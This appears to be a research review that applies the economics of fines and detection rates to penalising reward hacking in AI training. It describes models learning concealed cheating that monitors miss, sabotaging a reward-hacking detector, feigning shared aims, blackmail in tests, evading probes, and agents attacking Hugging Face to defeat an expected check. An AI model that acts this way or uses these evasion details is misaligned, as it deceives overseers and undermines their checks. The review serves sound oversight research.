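When a model's behavior can't be checked, it depends on what the model learned in training. The best evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments that Anthropic had used for its Claude models and where those cheats worked.

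The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials, Hochberg notes. In other tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

Rare checking has another drawback, which Becker's model leaves out. Even if a rare, heavy penalty outweighs the rewards for uncaught cheating on average, a model that cheats often in the meantime may also learn other kinds of misconduct. No experiment has yet varied p and F to measure their effect on this spread. In Jose and Stastny's replication, runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise in misconduct, so a penalty that kept cheating rare from the start would probably avoid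 the problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed only how the instructions described cheating. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its misconduct in other settings was 75–90% lower. Anthropic has started to use this method, called *inoculation prompting*, in training Claude. The proposed explanation is that a model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad characters. If it cheats against its instructions, training strengthens the whole character, but cheating with permission doesn't imply a bad character.

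Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions failed. They then tested whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced or frame a colleague to gain influence, and applied eight broader measures of misconduct. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on average (higher is worse). A prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" kept the scores close to those of models that had never cheated.

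Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same view before training, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model's answers endorsed cheating and defended it in debate. But once the model had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's stated values are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change it. Another group, whose work they cite, found no measurable benefit even from the prompts, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the tasks.

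A bigger worry is that the misconduct may remain but appear only in certain situations. After ordinary safety training, the Anthropic model behaved well in conversations, but up to 70% of the original misconduct remained in some tests where it acted as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar after inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When that instruction was present, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned even when the model had written its own training examples, and 21.6% were misaligned when another model had written them. Training on written-out reasoning reduced the problem in a different model. These experiments trained models to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning, which may be why their results were worse than Anthropic's.

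These results resemble the day-care study in reverse only by analogy. The fine damaged the parents' conscience, while permission preserved what looks like conscience in the model. The parents understood the fine and changed their minds about what they owed the teachers, whereas the prompt changed which patterns the training program strengthened, and nothing in these experiments shows that a model feels guilt or duty. A tax authority also has to work with whatever conscience its citizens already have, but a developer shapes the model's dispositions with the same training that applies the penalties. The two can conflict, as when a prompt calls cheating acceptable but the training deducts 50 points for it.

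## Penalties that reward concealment

A 50-point deduction applies only to cheating that a monitor notices, so it also makes going unnoticed more valuable. In Becker's argument, only the authority determines p, by deciding how much to check. If offenders can also lower p, a heavier penalty gives them more reason to do so.

### Offenders who pay to hide

Suppose the factory owner, who saves $900 by tipping a load, can spend $300 to hide it, which cuts the probability of detection from 0.2 to 0.05.

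| Fine | Expected fine, tipping openly | Cost of hiding plus expected fine | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | $350 | tips openly |
| $5,000 | $1,000 | $550 | tips and hides it |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $1,300 | complies |

If hiding were impossible, any fine above $4,500 would deter this owner. Because the owner can hide, it takes more than $12,000.

The economist Arun Malik argued in 1990 that the maximum fine can be a mistake when offenders spend money to hide what they do. A fine only moves money to the state, but the $300 each owner spends on hiding is a real cost to society. If 100 owners gain so much from tipping that no fine would stop them, a fine high enough to make hiding worthwhile wastes $30,000. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico added in 2006 that punishing concealment is of limited use, because offenders then have a reason to cover up the concealment as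 well.

In their 1990 article on enforcement costs, Polinsky and Shavell let p fall as the fine rises. If a 10% higher fine lowers p by 5%, the expected fine still rises by 4.5%. If it lowers p by 15%, the expected fine falls by 6.5%. The best fine is above their usual formula, h/p + k, in the first case and below it in the second, so they conclude that avoidance can raise or lower the best fine. They also mention that p might rise with the fine, since a higher fine can mean fewer offenders, and the police can then catch each one more easily.

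Their formula leaves out what offenders spend on hiding. If the price of an offence includes that spending, a higher fine can't make a single offence more attractive. Whatever the owner does to hide a load under the higher fine would have cost the same under the lower one, and the owner would have lost less if it failed.

A higher fine can still lead to more offences when a single payment hides many of them. Suppose an owner has ten loads, five that cost $900 each to truck and five that cost $300 each, and can pay $3,500 once to cut p from 0.2 to 0.02 for all of them. With a fine of $2,000, the owner does best by tipping the five expensive loads openly and trucking the rest. With a fine of $5,000, trucking any load is less expensive than tipping it openly, but the expected fine on a hidden load is only $100, so the owner pays to hide and tips all ten. A fine of $20,000 would stop the tipping.

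None of this yet favours frequent checks over heavy penalties. If hiding removes three quarters of the chance of detection, it saves the owner three quarters of pF, which is $750 both for a 20% chance of a $5,000 fine and for a 2% chance of a $50,000 fine. The two differ when the owner can still try to avoid paying after being caught. Suppose the owner can spend $10,000 to contest a fine and halve the chance of paying it. This isn't worth doing for a $5,000 fine, but it is for a $50,000 fine, where it lowers the expected cost of tipping from $1,000 to $700, so the owner tips.

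### Hidden cheating in training

Hochberg applies similar reasoning to an AI agent that learns from a series of tasks, some of which nobody can solve honestly. On each task the agent works honestly, cheats openly, cheats in a concealed way or reports that the task is impossible. Completing a task earns a reward of 1. In the same units, honest work on a solvable task lowers the agent's payoff by e, any cheating lowers it by k, and concealing the cheating lowers it by another c. The monitor's recall is d_O for open cheating and d_K for concealed cheating. Cheating counts as concealed if the monitor detects it less often than open cheating, whether or not the agent intends to hide it.

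The table shows the average payoffs under four policies. Hochberg's example uses illustrative values, not fitted to data: e = 0.05, k = 0.01, c = 0.02, d_O = 0.9 and d_K = 0.1. In the last column, the payment for a report, r, is 1, and the share of reports that the developer checks, σ, is 0.2.

| Action | No penalty | Caught cheats lose the reward | No cheating earns a reward | Caught cheats lose the reward, honest reports earn one |
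|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 1 − e = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 1 − k = 0.99 | 1 − d_O − k = 0.09 | −k = −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − c − k = 0.97 | 1 − d_K − c − k = 0.87 | −c − k = −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | r(1 − σ) = 0.8 |
| Report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | r = 1 |

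Without a penalty, open cheating pays best on every task. When caught cheats lose their reward, honest work becomes the best choice on tasks the agent knows it can solve. On unsolvable tasks honesty earns nothing, so the agent's best choice is concealed cheating. It beats open cheating whenever

d_O − d_K > c,

which means that the penalty it escapes is larger than the cost of concealment. The penalty removes cheating from unsolvable tasks only if concealed cheating also earns less than giving up, or

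d_K > 1 − c − k.

In the example, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating, and it catches 10%.

A developer might not notice the problem. Hochberg assumes that each action spreads or declines in proportion to how far its payoff is from the average. In the example, the penalty starts when open cheating is about 19 times as common as concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks. The payoffs imply that cheating then falls only from about a third of tasks to 30%, but the share of all tasks that the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, which makes the penalty look very successful.

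The switch can take a long time if concealed cheating is rare at first. In simulations with a small neural network, concealed cheating became the dominant behavior on unsolvable tasks after about 250 updates when it began at 1% of actions, but after more than 18,000 when it began at 0.1%. A penalty could therefore work throughout a short training run but fail in a longer one.

Concealment also requires a gap between d_O and d_K. A monitor that makes random mistakes has no such gap, which may be why random errors did so little harm in the experiments by Wong and colleagues.

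### Fines larger than the reward

Now add a fine φ for every flagged attempt, so that F is 1 + φ, and suppose that the monitor flags honest attempts at the rate α. Concealed cheating then beats open cheating when

F(d_O − d_K) > c,

and it earns less than giving up when

φ(d_K − α) > 1 − d_K − c − k.

The rate α matters because an agent that honestly gives up may also be fined. As with the factory owner, only the difference between the two detection rates deters the agent.

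A moderate fine can favor concealment over open cheating, but a very large one deters both. In the example, withholding the reward alone makes concealed cheating worth 0.78 more than open cheating. Each increase in the fine widens this gap, yet concealed cheating still pays until φ reaches 0.87/0.1, or 8.7 times the reward. A fine of 4 would therefore widen the gap and leave concealed cheating profitable, while a fine of 10 would make both kinds of cheating unprofitable.

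False positives raise the fine needed. If the monitor flags 5% of honest attempts, the fine φ has to be above 17.4. At that level, honest work on a solvable task earns only 0.03 on average, because fines for false positives cancel nearly all of the reward. If the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work, no fine can make concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks worse than giving up.

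Hochberg's monitor looks at every task, but the same arithmetic covers rare checks. If the monitor checks a random share a of tasks and makes no false accusations, concealed cheating stops paying when

aF × d_K > 1 − c − k.

In the example, aF has to be above 9.7. That requires a penalty F of more than 48.5 when the developer checks 20% of tasks, 194 at 5% and 485 at 2%. Only the product of a and F matters, so a more severe penalty can make up for rarer checks, as in Becker's argument. But the familiar penalties of 5, 20 and 50 are all about ten times too small, and an algorithm that caps penalties might not be able to apply one of 485.

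Three monitors that each catch 10% of concealed cheating, and make their mistakes independently, together catch 27%. This lowers the F needed when every task is checked from 9.7 to 3.6. Removing concealed cheating with no fine beyond the lost reward would take 34 such monitors. No number of monitors would be enough if they all shared a blind spot containing more than 3% of concealed cheating.

A developer would struggle to choose the right fine because it depends on d_K. The developer can't tell from the monitor's flags how much the monitor misses, and flags could fall whether the fine is large enough or too small.

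### Tasks the agent might not be able to solve

Agents often don't know whether they can solve a task. Let w be the probability that a task is unsolvable, as far as the agent can tell. Honest work then earns (1 − w)(1 − e) on average, while concealed cheating earns the same on every task. When caught cheats lose only their reward, the agent does better by concealing if

w > 1 − (1 − d_K − c − k)/(1 − e).

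In the example, this threshold is about 0.08, so an agent that sees even a one-in-ten chance of failure does better by cheating secretly than by trying.

Concealed cheating can then spread to tasks the agent could have solved. When Hochberg gave a simulated agent a noisy hint about which tasks were solvable, it ended up cheating and hiding it on 43% of the solvable ones. When 30% of tasks were unsolvable and the agent had no hint, it at first came to work honestly on nearly every task, but later it cheated and hid it on all of them. A developer who stopped watching during the honest phase would have wrongly concluded that the agent had settled on honest work.

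### Removing the reward for cheating

A developer can repair the test that the agent exploits, so that cheating earns nothing whether or not anyone detects it. Concealment then only lowers the agent's reward. In the example, concealed cheating earns −0.03 after the repair, less than honest work or giving up at every value of w. Cheating still declines slowly on unsolvable tasks, because an attempt lowers the agent's reward by only 0.01.

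Repairing the flaws is the most reliable of the policies that Hochberg compares, but developers have to find them first. They usually learn of a flaw because a monitor has caught an agent exploiting it, so repairs can also favour cheating that monitors miss. Scoring answers against tests that the agent has never seen helps with undiscovered flaws.

### Paying for honest reports

Developers can instead give agents a better option when a task is impossible. Kaplow and Shavell made the economic case for rewarding candour in a 1994 article on self-reporting. In their scheme, anyone who reports their own violation pays a reduced fine equal to the expected one. An owner who can't hide and faces a 20% chance of a $5,000 fine would instead pay $1,000 for certain. The expected cost of tipping stays the same, but the state doesn't have to investigate people who have come forward, and they no longer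 bear any risk.

When offenders can hide, they gain from reporting themselves only if the reduced fine is less than what they expect to lose by hiding. The owner who can hide a load for $300 expects to lose $550 in total, including an average of $250 in fines. If the reduced fine is just below $550, tipping costs the owner almost the same as before, but the state collects nearly $550 instead of an average of $250, and nobody wastes money on hiding.

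The same competition determines how much honesty must be rewarded in Hochberg's example. A correct report has to earn more than concealed cheating, which requires a reward of 0.87, nearly as much as for solving a task. With three independent monitors, 0.70 would be enough. The comparison with law isn't exact, because the owner confesses to a violation and pays less, while the agent earns a reward for not committing one.

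Rewarding reports so highly encourages false ones. Suppose the developer gives a reward of 1 for a report, but nothing if a check finds it false. An agent that knows it can solve a task then gains from a false report unless the developer checks more than 5% of reports.

Too many checks cause a different problem when the agent is unsure, because a mistaken report also earns nothing. With checks on 20% of reports, the agent does best by working honestly when w is below 0.08 and by reporting when w is above 0.35. Between those values, it does best by cheating and concealing it. Checking 14% of reports would eliminate this range, while checking fewer would lead the agent to file reports on tasks it should have attempted. As with the fine, the developer can't calculate the right share without knowing d_K.

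The order in which the developer introduces the penalty and the reward for reporting also matters. When Hochberg simulated a single network that handled all the tasks, concealed cheating still dominated the unsolvable ones in 50 of 100 runs after 8,000 updates, even though reporting earned more reward. With the Adam optimiser, it did so in all 50 runs. The network probably learned from solvable tasks not to report, and this carried over to unsolvable ones. When the reward for reporting was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. These networks had only eight hidden units, so the proportions may not hold for language models, but introducing the reward first takes a developer little extra effort.

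Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog have tried a more direct form of self-reporting, which they call self-incrimination. They train an agent to produce a visible signal when it misbehaves. The signal accompanies the misbehaviour, whereas a report in Hochberg's model replaces it. In tests across 15 environments unlike those used in training, this training significantly reduced the number of successful attacks that went undetected, and did better than separate monitors of similar ability.

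### What happened in training experiments

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a second model, reading its reasoning, caught it cheating. According to Hochberg, after limited training the model was more capable and better aligned than one trained without the penalty. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. Wang and colleagues also cite the experiment as showing that training against a reasoning monitor teaches a model to hide its intent. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning and accept some loss of performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

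Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how well the monitor detects disguised misbehaviour. In a 2025 study, Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to penalise models. Models trained with a less accurate detector learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of their responses, while those trained with a more accurate one answered honestly. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that penalising cheating during training prevented both the cheating and its spread to wider misconduct. However, their model cheated blatantly, which made the cheating much easier to detect than the misbehaviour in Hochberg's example.

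The clearest evidence on penalty size comes from 2026 training runs by Taufeeque and colleagues, which Hochberg reanalysed. They rewarded coding models for passing a visible test and penalised them according to a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They counted a model as deceptive if its pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points higher than the rate at which its answers passed all the tests.

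| Penalty | Runs | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 14% |

Heavier penalties were associated with less cheating, not just with better-hidden cheating. This counts against the simplest reading of Hochberg's argument, that penalties mostly lead to misbehaviour being hidden, but it fits the prediction that a large enough penalty can eliminate misbehaviour. However, the penalty applied to every output, so these runs didn't test heavy penalties with rare checks. Stronger regularisation, a training term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, was also associated with much smaller gaps.

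The probe's scores alone would have been a poor guide to which models to trust. The probe gave low scores to 119 of the 266 penalised runs in the main analysis, but 75 of those runs had gaps of more than 10 points.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

OpenAI's policy of leaving the rewards of flagged samples unchanged corresponds to the no-penalty column in Hochberg's example. In that column, concealed cheating receives slightly less reward than open cheating, so training does not favour concealment. But training also keeps rewarding cheating that the monitor has already found, unless the developer uses the flags to repair the tasks.

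OpenAI does let other checks affect the reward. It is expanding its graders to score how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. According to Hochberg, the graders also reward a model for correctly pointing out a broken task, asking what the task means or stopping safely. If the graders lower the reward for misbehaviour they detect, they combine a penalty of the kind Hochberg studied with a reward for honest reports.

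A monitor that plays no part in training can also test whether a penalty has worked. In Hochberg's example, a separate monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating, compared with 10% for the training monitor. The separate monitor flags 18% of tasks and the training monitor 3%, whereas both would flag almost none if the penalty had removed cheating. Running both on about 50 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare, careful checks are therefore well suited to testing a penalty, even when they are too rare to teach the model much. The test fails if both monitors miss the same kinds of cheating, or if the agent recognises when someone is testing it.

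### Evidence that an agent can erase

How well severe penalties work against concealment depends on whether any evidence survives. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study agents that can hide misconduct and alter records. They find that agents not deterred by stronger auditing respond by hiding their violations better. Even so, rare audits can deter every type of agent if some evidence survives concealment and agents can't learn in advance which actions will be audited. This is possible because the developer writes the agent's training objective, so a penalty can go beyond taking back the reward.

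With Hochberg's numbers, F has to be larger when less evidence of cheating survives for a check to find. If 2% of tasks are checked, F has to be above 485 when a check finds one concealed cheat in ten, and above 4,850 when it finds one in a hundred. If checks find none, no finite F is large enough. The same is true if an agent knows in advance which tasks the developer will audit, because it can limit its cheating to the others.

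Gans and Holden argue that when agents can erase the evidence, deterrence has to come from making violations less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or from making concealment more expensive or limiting the ways to do it. In the factory owner's case, with a fine of $5,000, raising the price of hiding a load from $300 to $700 would bring the total expected cost of hidden tipping to $950. The owner would then pay $900 for the truck instead, even though the fine and the number of inspections stayed the same.

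Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means. They kept attacking because they expected a check on whether they had used the intended method, and they looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check.

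The incident shows that agents may try to hide what they have done merely because they expect someone to check, though, as Hochberg acknowledges, it doesn't show that training against a monitor had selected for concealment. It also fits the idea that impossible tasks are the most dangerous. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a shared message board. The agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

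## Experiments on penalty size and checking rate in language models

Four training experiments from 2026 varied how often a model's outputs were checked, how heavily training penalised what the checks found, or both. All four used small open models.

| Experiment | Largest model trained | Outputs checked | Penalty | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | 2%, 5% or 20% | Heavier when checks are rarer | Quality, as judged by other models |
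| Wong and colleagues | 4 billion | All | 1.5, 3 or 6 points | Share of training runs that end in cheating |
| Li and colleagues | 4 billion | 10% to 100% of those that pass a cheap test | 3 to 15 points | Share of outputs that cheat |
| Moya and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 25%, 50% or 100% of those that pass | Correction grows when checks are rarer | Share of answers that are correct |

Only Wang and colleagues set out to test Becker's argument itself.

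### A test of Becker's trade

Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to answer general requests. The proxy reward came from another small model, which picked the better of two answers about 80% of the time. The gold reward, a stand-in for true quality that required no human ratings, was the average score of two larger reward models.

A violation in this experiment is an answer that the proxy overrates, and the amount of overrating varies. Fabrication is one example. Before reinforcement learning, the model invented details in 83% of its answers about studies, laws and novels that don't exist. After training against this proxy without audits, it did so in 97%.

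Each run lasted 600 steps and produced about 307,000 answers. The gold reward models scored about 6,000 of them at an audit probability of 0.02 and about 61,000 at 0.2. The researchers used the three pairs of p and F with an expected penalty of 1. They chose that value after short trial runs in which expected penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 closed only 17% and 20% of the gap in overrating between no audits and full gold reward, while 1 closed 44%.

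Audits put gold reward into training, so gold reward was no longer a neutral measure of the result. Two Gemma 4 models therefore compared each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers from before reinforcement learning. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. The last column of the table shows how much of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in gold reward.

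| Condition | Answers audited | Fine (F) | Win rate | Proxy gain not backed by gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | – | 0.666 | 41% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 20% |
| Middle pair | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 21% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 11% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 37% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 5% |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | none |

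With the expected penalty held constant, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Under Becker's argument, it should not have changed. The interval was entirely above zero, which Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand would favour frequent checks. An interval within 0.03 of zero would have supported Becker.

The win rate rose by 0.037 between audit rates of 2% and 5%, but by only 0.005 between 5% and 20%. Each condition had three runs, and those at 5% varied the most, so it is hard to tell whether the win rate improves gradually or jumps at a threshold somewhere between 2% and 5%. The middle pair of penalty and audit rate also had the largest gain per audit, at 0.0028 per thousand audits over the condition with no audits, compared with about 0.001 for the rare, severe audits and 0.0008 for the frequent, mild ones.

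Rare, severe audits halved the share of proxy gain that wasn't matched by a gain in gold reward, and did about as well on this measure as the middle pair of penalty size and checking rate. The models' answers improved only slightly, with average gold reward rising from 1.67 to 1.72, so the share fell mainly because the models collected less undeserved proxy reward.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, because a few heavily fined answers dominated each update when audits were rare. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at p = 0.02, compared with −1.3 without audits. They didn't test the same average fine without the noise, so the size of this effect is unknown.

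### Fines or extra information

The comparison has a confound, because an audit replaces the proxy reward with the gold one as well as imposing a fine. Let ρ be the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer and τ the tolerance. If ρ is above τ, the answer loses on average

pρ + pF(ρ − τ).

Holding pF at 1 keeps the second term constant, but the first still grows with p. With an excess of 2 and a tolerance of 1, the average loss is 1.04 at p = 0.02, 1.10 at p = 0.05 and 1.40 at p = 0.2. The average penalty was therefore about a third larger at the highest audit rate than at the lowest. For answers within the tolerance, which incur no fine, the average correction was ten times as large.

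Audits without fines show how much the gold reward contributes alone. At p = 0.05, these audits raised the win rate by 0.014, about a third of the 0.043 gain from audits with fines. Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence explains most of the effect. That conclusion is reasonable at 5%, but they ran this control only at that rate, and the slope depends on the results at 2% and 20%.

Their other results allow a rough guess at the effect of the extra gold reward. Gold reward for every answer raised the win rate by 0.091. Linear interpolation between no audits, the control and full gold reward gives a gain of about 0.006 at 2% and 0.026 at 20%. If these estimates are right, extra gold reward would account for about half of the 0.042 difference between the rare and frequent audits. It would also account for the whole benefit of the rare audits, which would mean the fine of 50 added nothing.

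A cleaner experiment would deduct only the fine from an audited answer's proxy reward. The average penalty would then be ρ − τ at every audit rate, and gold reward would enter training only through the fine. A further set of runs could deduct exactly ρ − τ from every answer, which would remove the noise and show how much it matters. Some of the models with rare audits should also train for longer, until they have received as many fines as the models audited more often. If they caught up, the only drawback of rare audits would be that training takes longer.

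The targeted audits checked an answer whenever its proxy score was more than a set margin above the score from a second proxy built on a different model. They had the highest win rate of any partial audit, but they checked more answers than planned because the two proxies' scores diverged as training went on. Per answer checked, they did no better than random checks of 5% of answers.

A fixed threshold can also cause *bunching*, as when taxpayers report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the model learned where the threshold was.

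### Heavier penalties when a monitor reads everything

Wong and colleagues checked every output, so their experiment tests penalty size and the monitor's recall, but not rare checking. They ran each condition ten times on the programming problems with a loophole. Their main monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. A correct answer earned 3 points, and they set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times that amount. They also varied the score above which the probe flagged an output, with a higher threshold producing fewer flags.

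The rule for imperfect checks, a(d − α)F > g, gives a prediction for each setting. When cheating began to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and earned about 1.55 on average, while an uncaught cheat earned 3.5. The extra expected penalty for cheating therefore had to exceed 1.95 to deter it. The table uses the probe's recall for d and its false-positive rate for α, both from before training.

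| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Penalty | Extra expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.13 | 0.8% | 3 | 0.37 |
| Standard | 0.51 | 9.6% | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Standard | 0.51 | 9.6% | 3 | 1.24 |
| Loose | 0.88 | 39.7% | 3 | 1.45 |
| Standard | 0.51 | 9.6% | 6 | 2.48 |

Only the penalty of 6 passes. The results roughly agree with this. Light penalties and the strict threshold did nothing to stop cheating, most runs with the standard settings still ended in cheating, and both heavier penalties and higher recall suppressed it better. The match can't be exact because GRPO rescales penalties and because recall changes during training.

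Heavier penalties encourage the model to adapt to the monitor, which changes the monitor's recall. When the monitor made up a larger share of the reward early in training, the model tended to cheat less (a correlation of −0.65), but its internal activity also tended to shift in ways that lowered the probe's scores (a much weaker correlation of −0.24).

In one run with the loose threshold, cheating never appeared, yet the probe's recall on a fixed set of known cheats fell from 89% to 48%. Every flag in that run was a false positive, so the model had been learning to avoid false positives, which made the probe worse at catching real cheats. Someone watching only the model's outputs would have seen no cheating and missed the probe's decline.

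Very heavy penalties could also destroy the model's usefulness. When the deduction was proportional to the probe's score and had a weight of 2, four runs in ten collapsed into answers that made no attempt at the problem. Nearly every serious attempt was losing some reward by then, so a useless answer with a low probe score could earn more. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed this way.

Realistic monitors make mistakes in patterns that a model can exploit, unlike the simulated monitors, whose errors were random. Adding more monitors may not remove those patterns. Training a model against one language-model judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30–34%.

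Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged outputs from training instead of penalizing them. This prevented the shift in internal activity, but cheating still emerged, including in four of ten runs where the monitor's labels were perfect. A dropped output does not affect the weights, so training never discourages the cheating in it. Meanwhile, outputs that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem did not count as cheating and kept their full reward.

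### Half the checks and a heavier penalty

Li and colleagues used the same programming problems and rewards (3.5 for a passing cheat, 0.5 for an honest failure), but in most runs they checked only some of the outputs that passed the initial test. The fourth column gives the share of passing outputs audited multiplied by the reward a caught cheat lost, and the last column gives cheating over the final ten steps of training.

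| Audited | How they chose outputs | Reward for a caught cheat | Share × loss | Outputs that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 0.5 | 3 | 1–21% |
| 100% | All | −2.5 | 6 | 0% |
| 40% | Single outputs at random | −11.5 | 6 | Under 2% in one run, 14% in another |
| 40% | Whole groups at random | −11.5 | 6 | Over 30% |
| 33% | Single outputs at random | −2.5 | 2 | 46–56% |
| 20% | Groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 1.2 | 0.1–0.3% |
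| 10% | Groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.6 | 40–45% |
| 10% | Groups with fewest passes | −11.5 | 1.5 | 8% |

The size of the penalty mattered even when every output was checked. When a caught cheat earned the same reward as an honest failure, between 1% and 21% of outputs were still cheats at the end of training, depending on the run. In a group where every passing output is a cheat and the rest fail, this rule gives all outputs the same score, so the group provides no training signal. When a caught cheat earned less than an honest failure, training favored failing honestly over cheating, and cheating disappeared in all three runs.

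Beyond that point, a heavier penalty was a poor substitute for checks. A loss of 6 almost eliminated cheating when 20% of passing outputs were audited. Halving the audit rate to 10% and raising the loss to 15 increased the product of the two from 1.2 to 1.5, which should have made deterrence slightly stronger by Becker's rule. Cheating fell to 2% of outputs at first, but then rose again. It reached 45% within ten steps when Li and colleagues continued the run with a fresh optimiser.

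This is a single run, but the likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which removes most of the difference between a loss of 6 and one of 15. Two other runs support this explanation. Cutting the penalty so that a caught cheat earned −0.25 instead of −2.5 still suppressed cheating when audits covered 33% of passing outputs. When audits covered only 10%, multiplying their effect on the advantages by 3.1 after the division cut cheating to 0.04%. In that run, severity did make up for fewer checks, because the division no longer cancelled it.

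The weighted correction that Moya and colleagues used also reduced cheating at all three of their audit rates. But their lowest rate was 25%, where a weighted penalty has a variance of 3, compared with 49 at the 2% rate that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Larger models

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) describes a related training experiment whose largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, has about 20 billion parameters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained it on programming problems with known loopholes. They built their monitor before training, using invented examples of the model exploiting those loopholes. During training, tokens the monitor flagged lost reward, and heavily flagged answers also lost the reward for passing the tests.

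The model learned to cheat often without the monitor, but with it, cheating stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the model solved more new problems honestly. A simpler probe did about as well. Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied neither the penalty nor the checking rate, so their result doesn't test Becker's argument that severe penalties can make up for rare checks, but it shows that constant checks with an accurate monitor can work in a larger model. In a separate test on 553 answers from a model that had learned to cheat, the monitor caught every cheat and raised only 14 false alarms. The probe that Wong and colleagues used caught about half of the cheats at its standard threshold, which may be why their penalties so often failed.

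The method of applying the penalty also mattered. In some runs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the monitor's score, instead of deducting reward. By step 720, the monitor no longer flagged known examples of cheating in those models. It still flagged nearly all of them in models trained with reward deductions.

### Telling a model about checks and fines

Other experiments used much larger models and described a check or a fine in the prompt without changing the weights, so they tested foreseen penalties instead of experienced ones. *Truthgate* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet on 60 programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It reports that the model cheated on 22 of them, but on only 8 when a notice said that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript. The notice mentioned no penalty, so the prospect of detection was enough to change the model's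 behaviour.

This doesn't hold for every model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested a "guardian" cue, named after the criminologists' term for someone whose presence discourages an offence. The cue lowered GPT-5.6's cheating from 97% to 75% of trials but had no clear effect on a DeepSeek or a Qwen model. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

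Mentioning a fine could make models less likely to follow a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models, most with between 24 billion and a trillion parameters, to choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest one cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When told only the rule, ten models always complied and the other two usually did. Seven of the twelve complied less often when they were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 100% to 48%.

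A risk-neutral buyer gains on average by breaking the rule whenever the chance of an audit is below 100%, because the fine only equals the saving. The models that switched therefore acted as Becker's offender would, although they had obeyed the same rule when the prompt stated no fine for breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the day-care fine. They also tested larger fines but raised the stated likelihood of an audit at the same time, from "unlikely" to "possible" to "likely", so the experiment can't separate the effect of severity from that of certainty.
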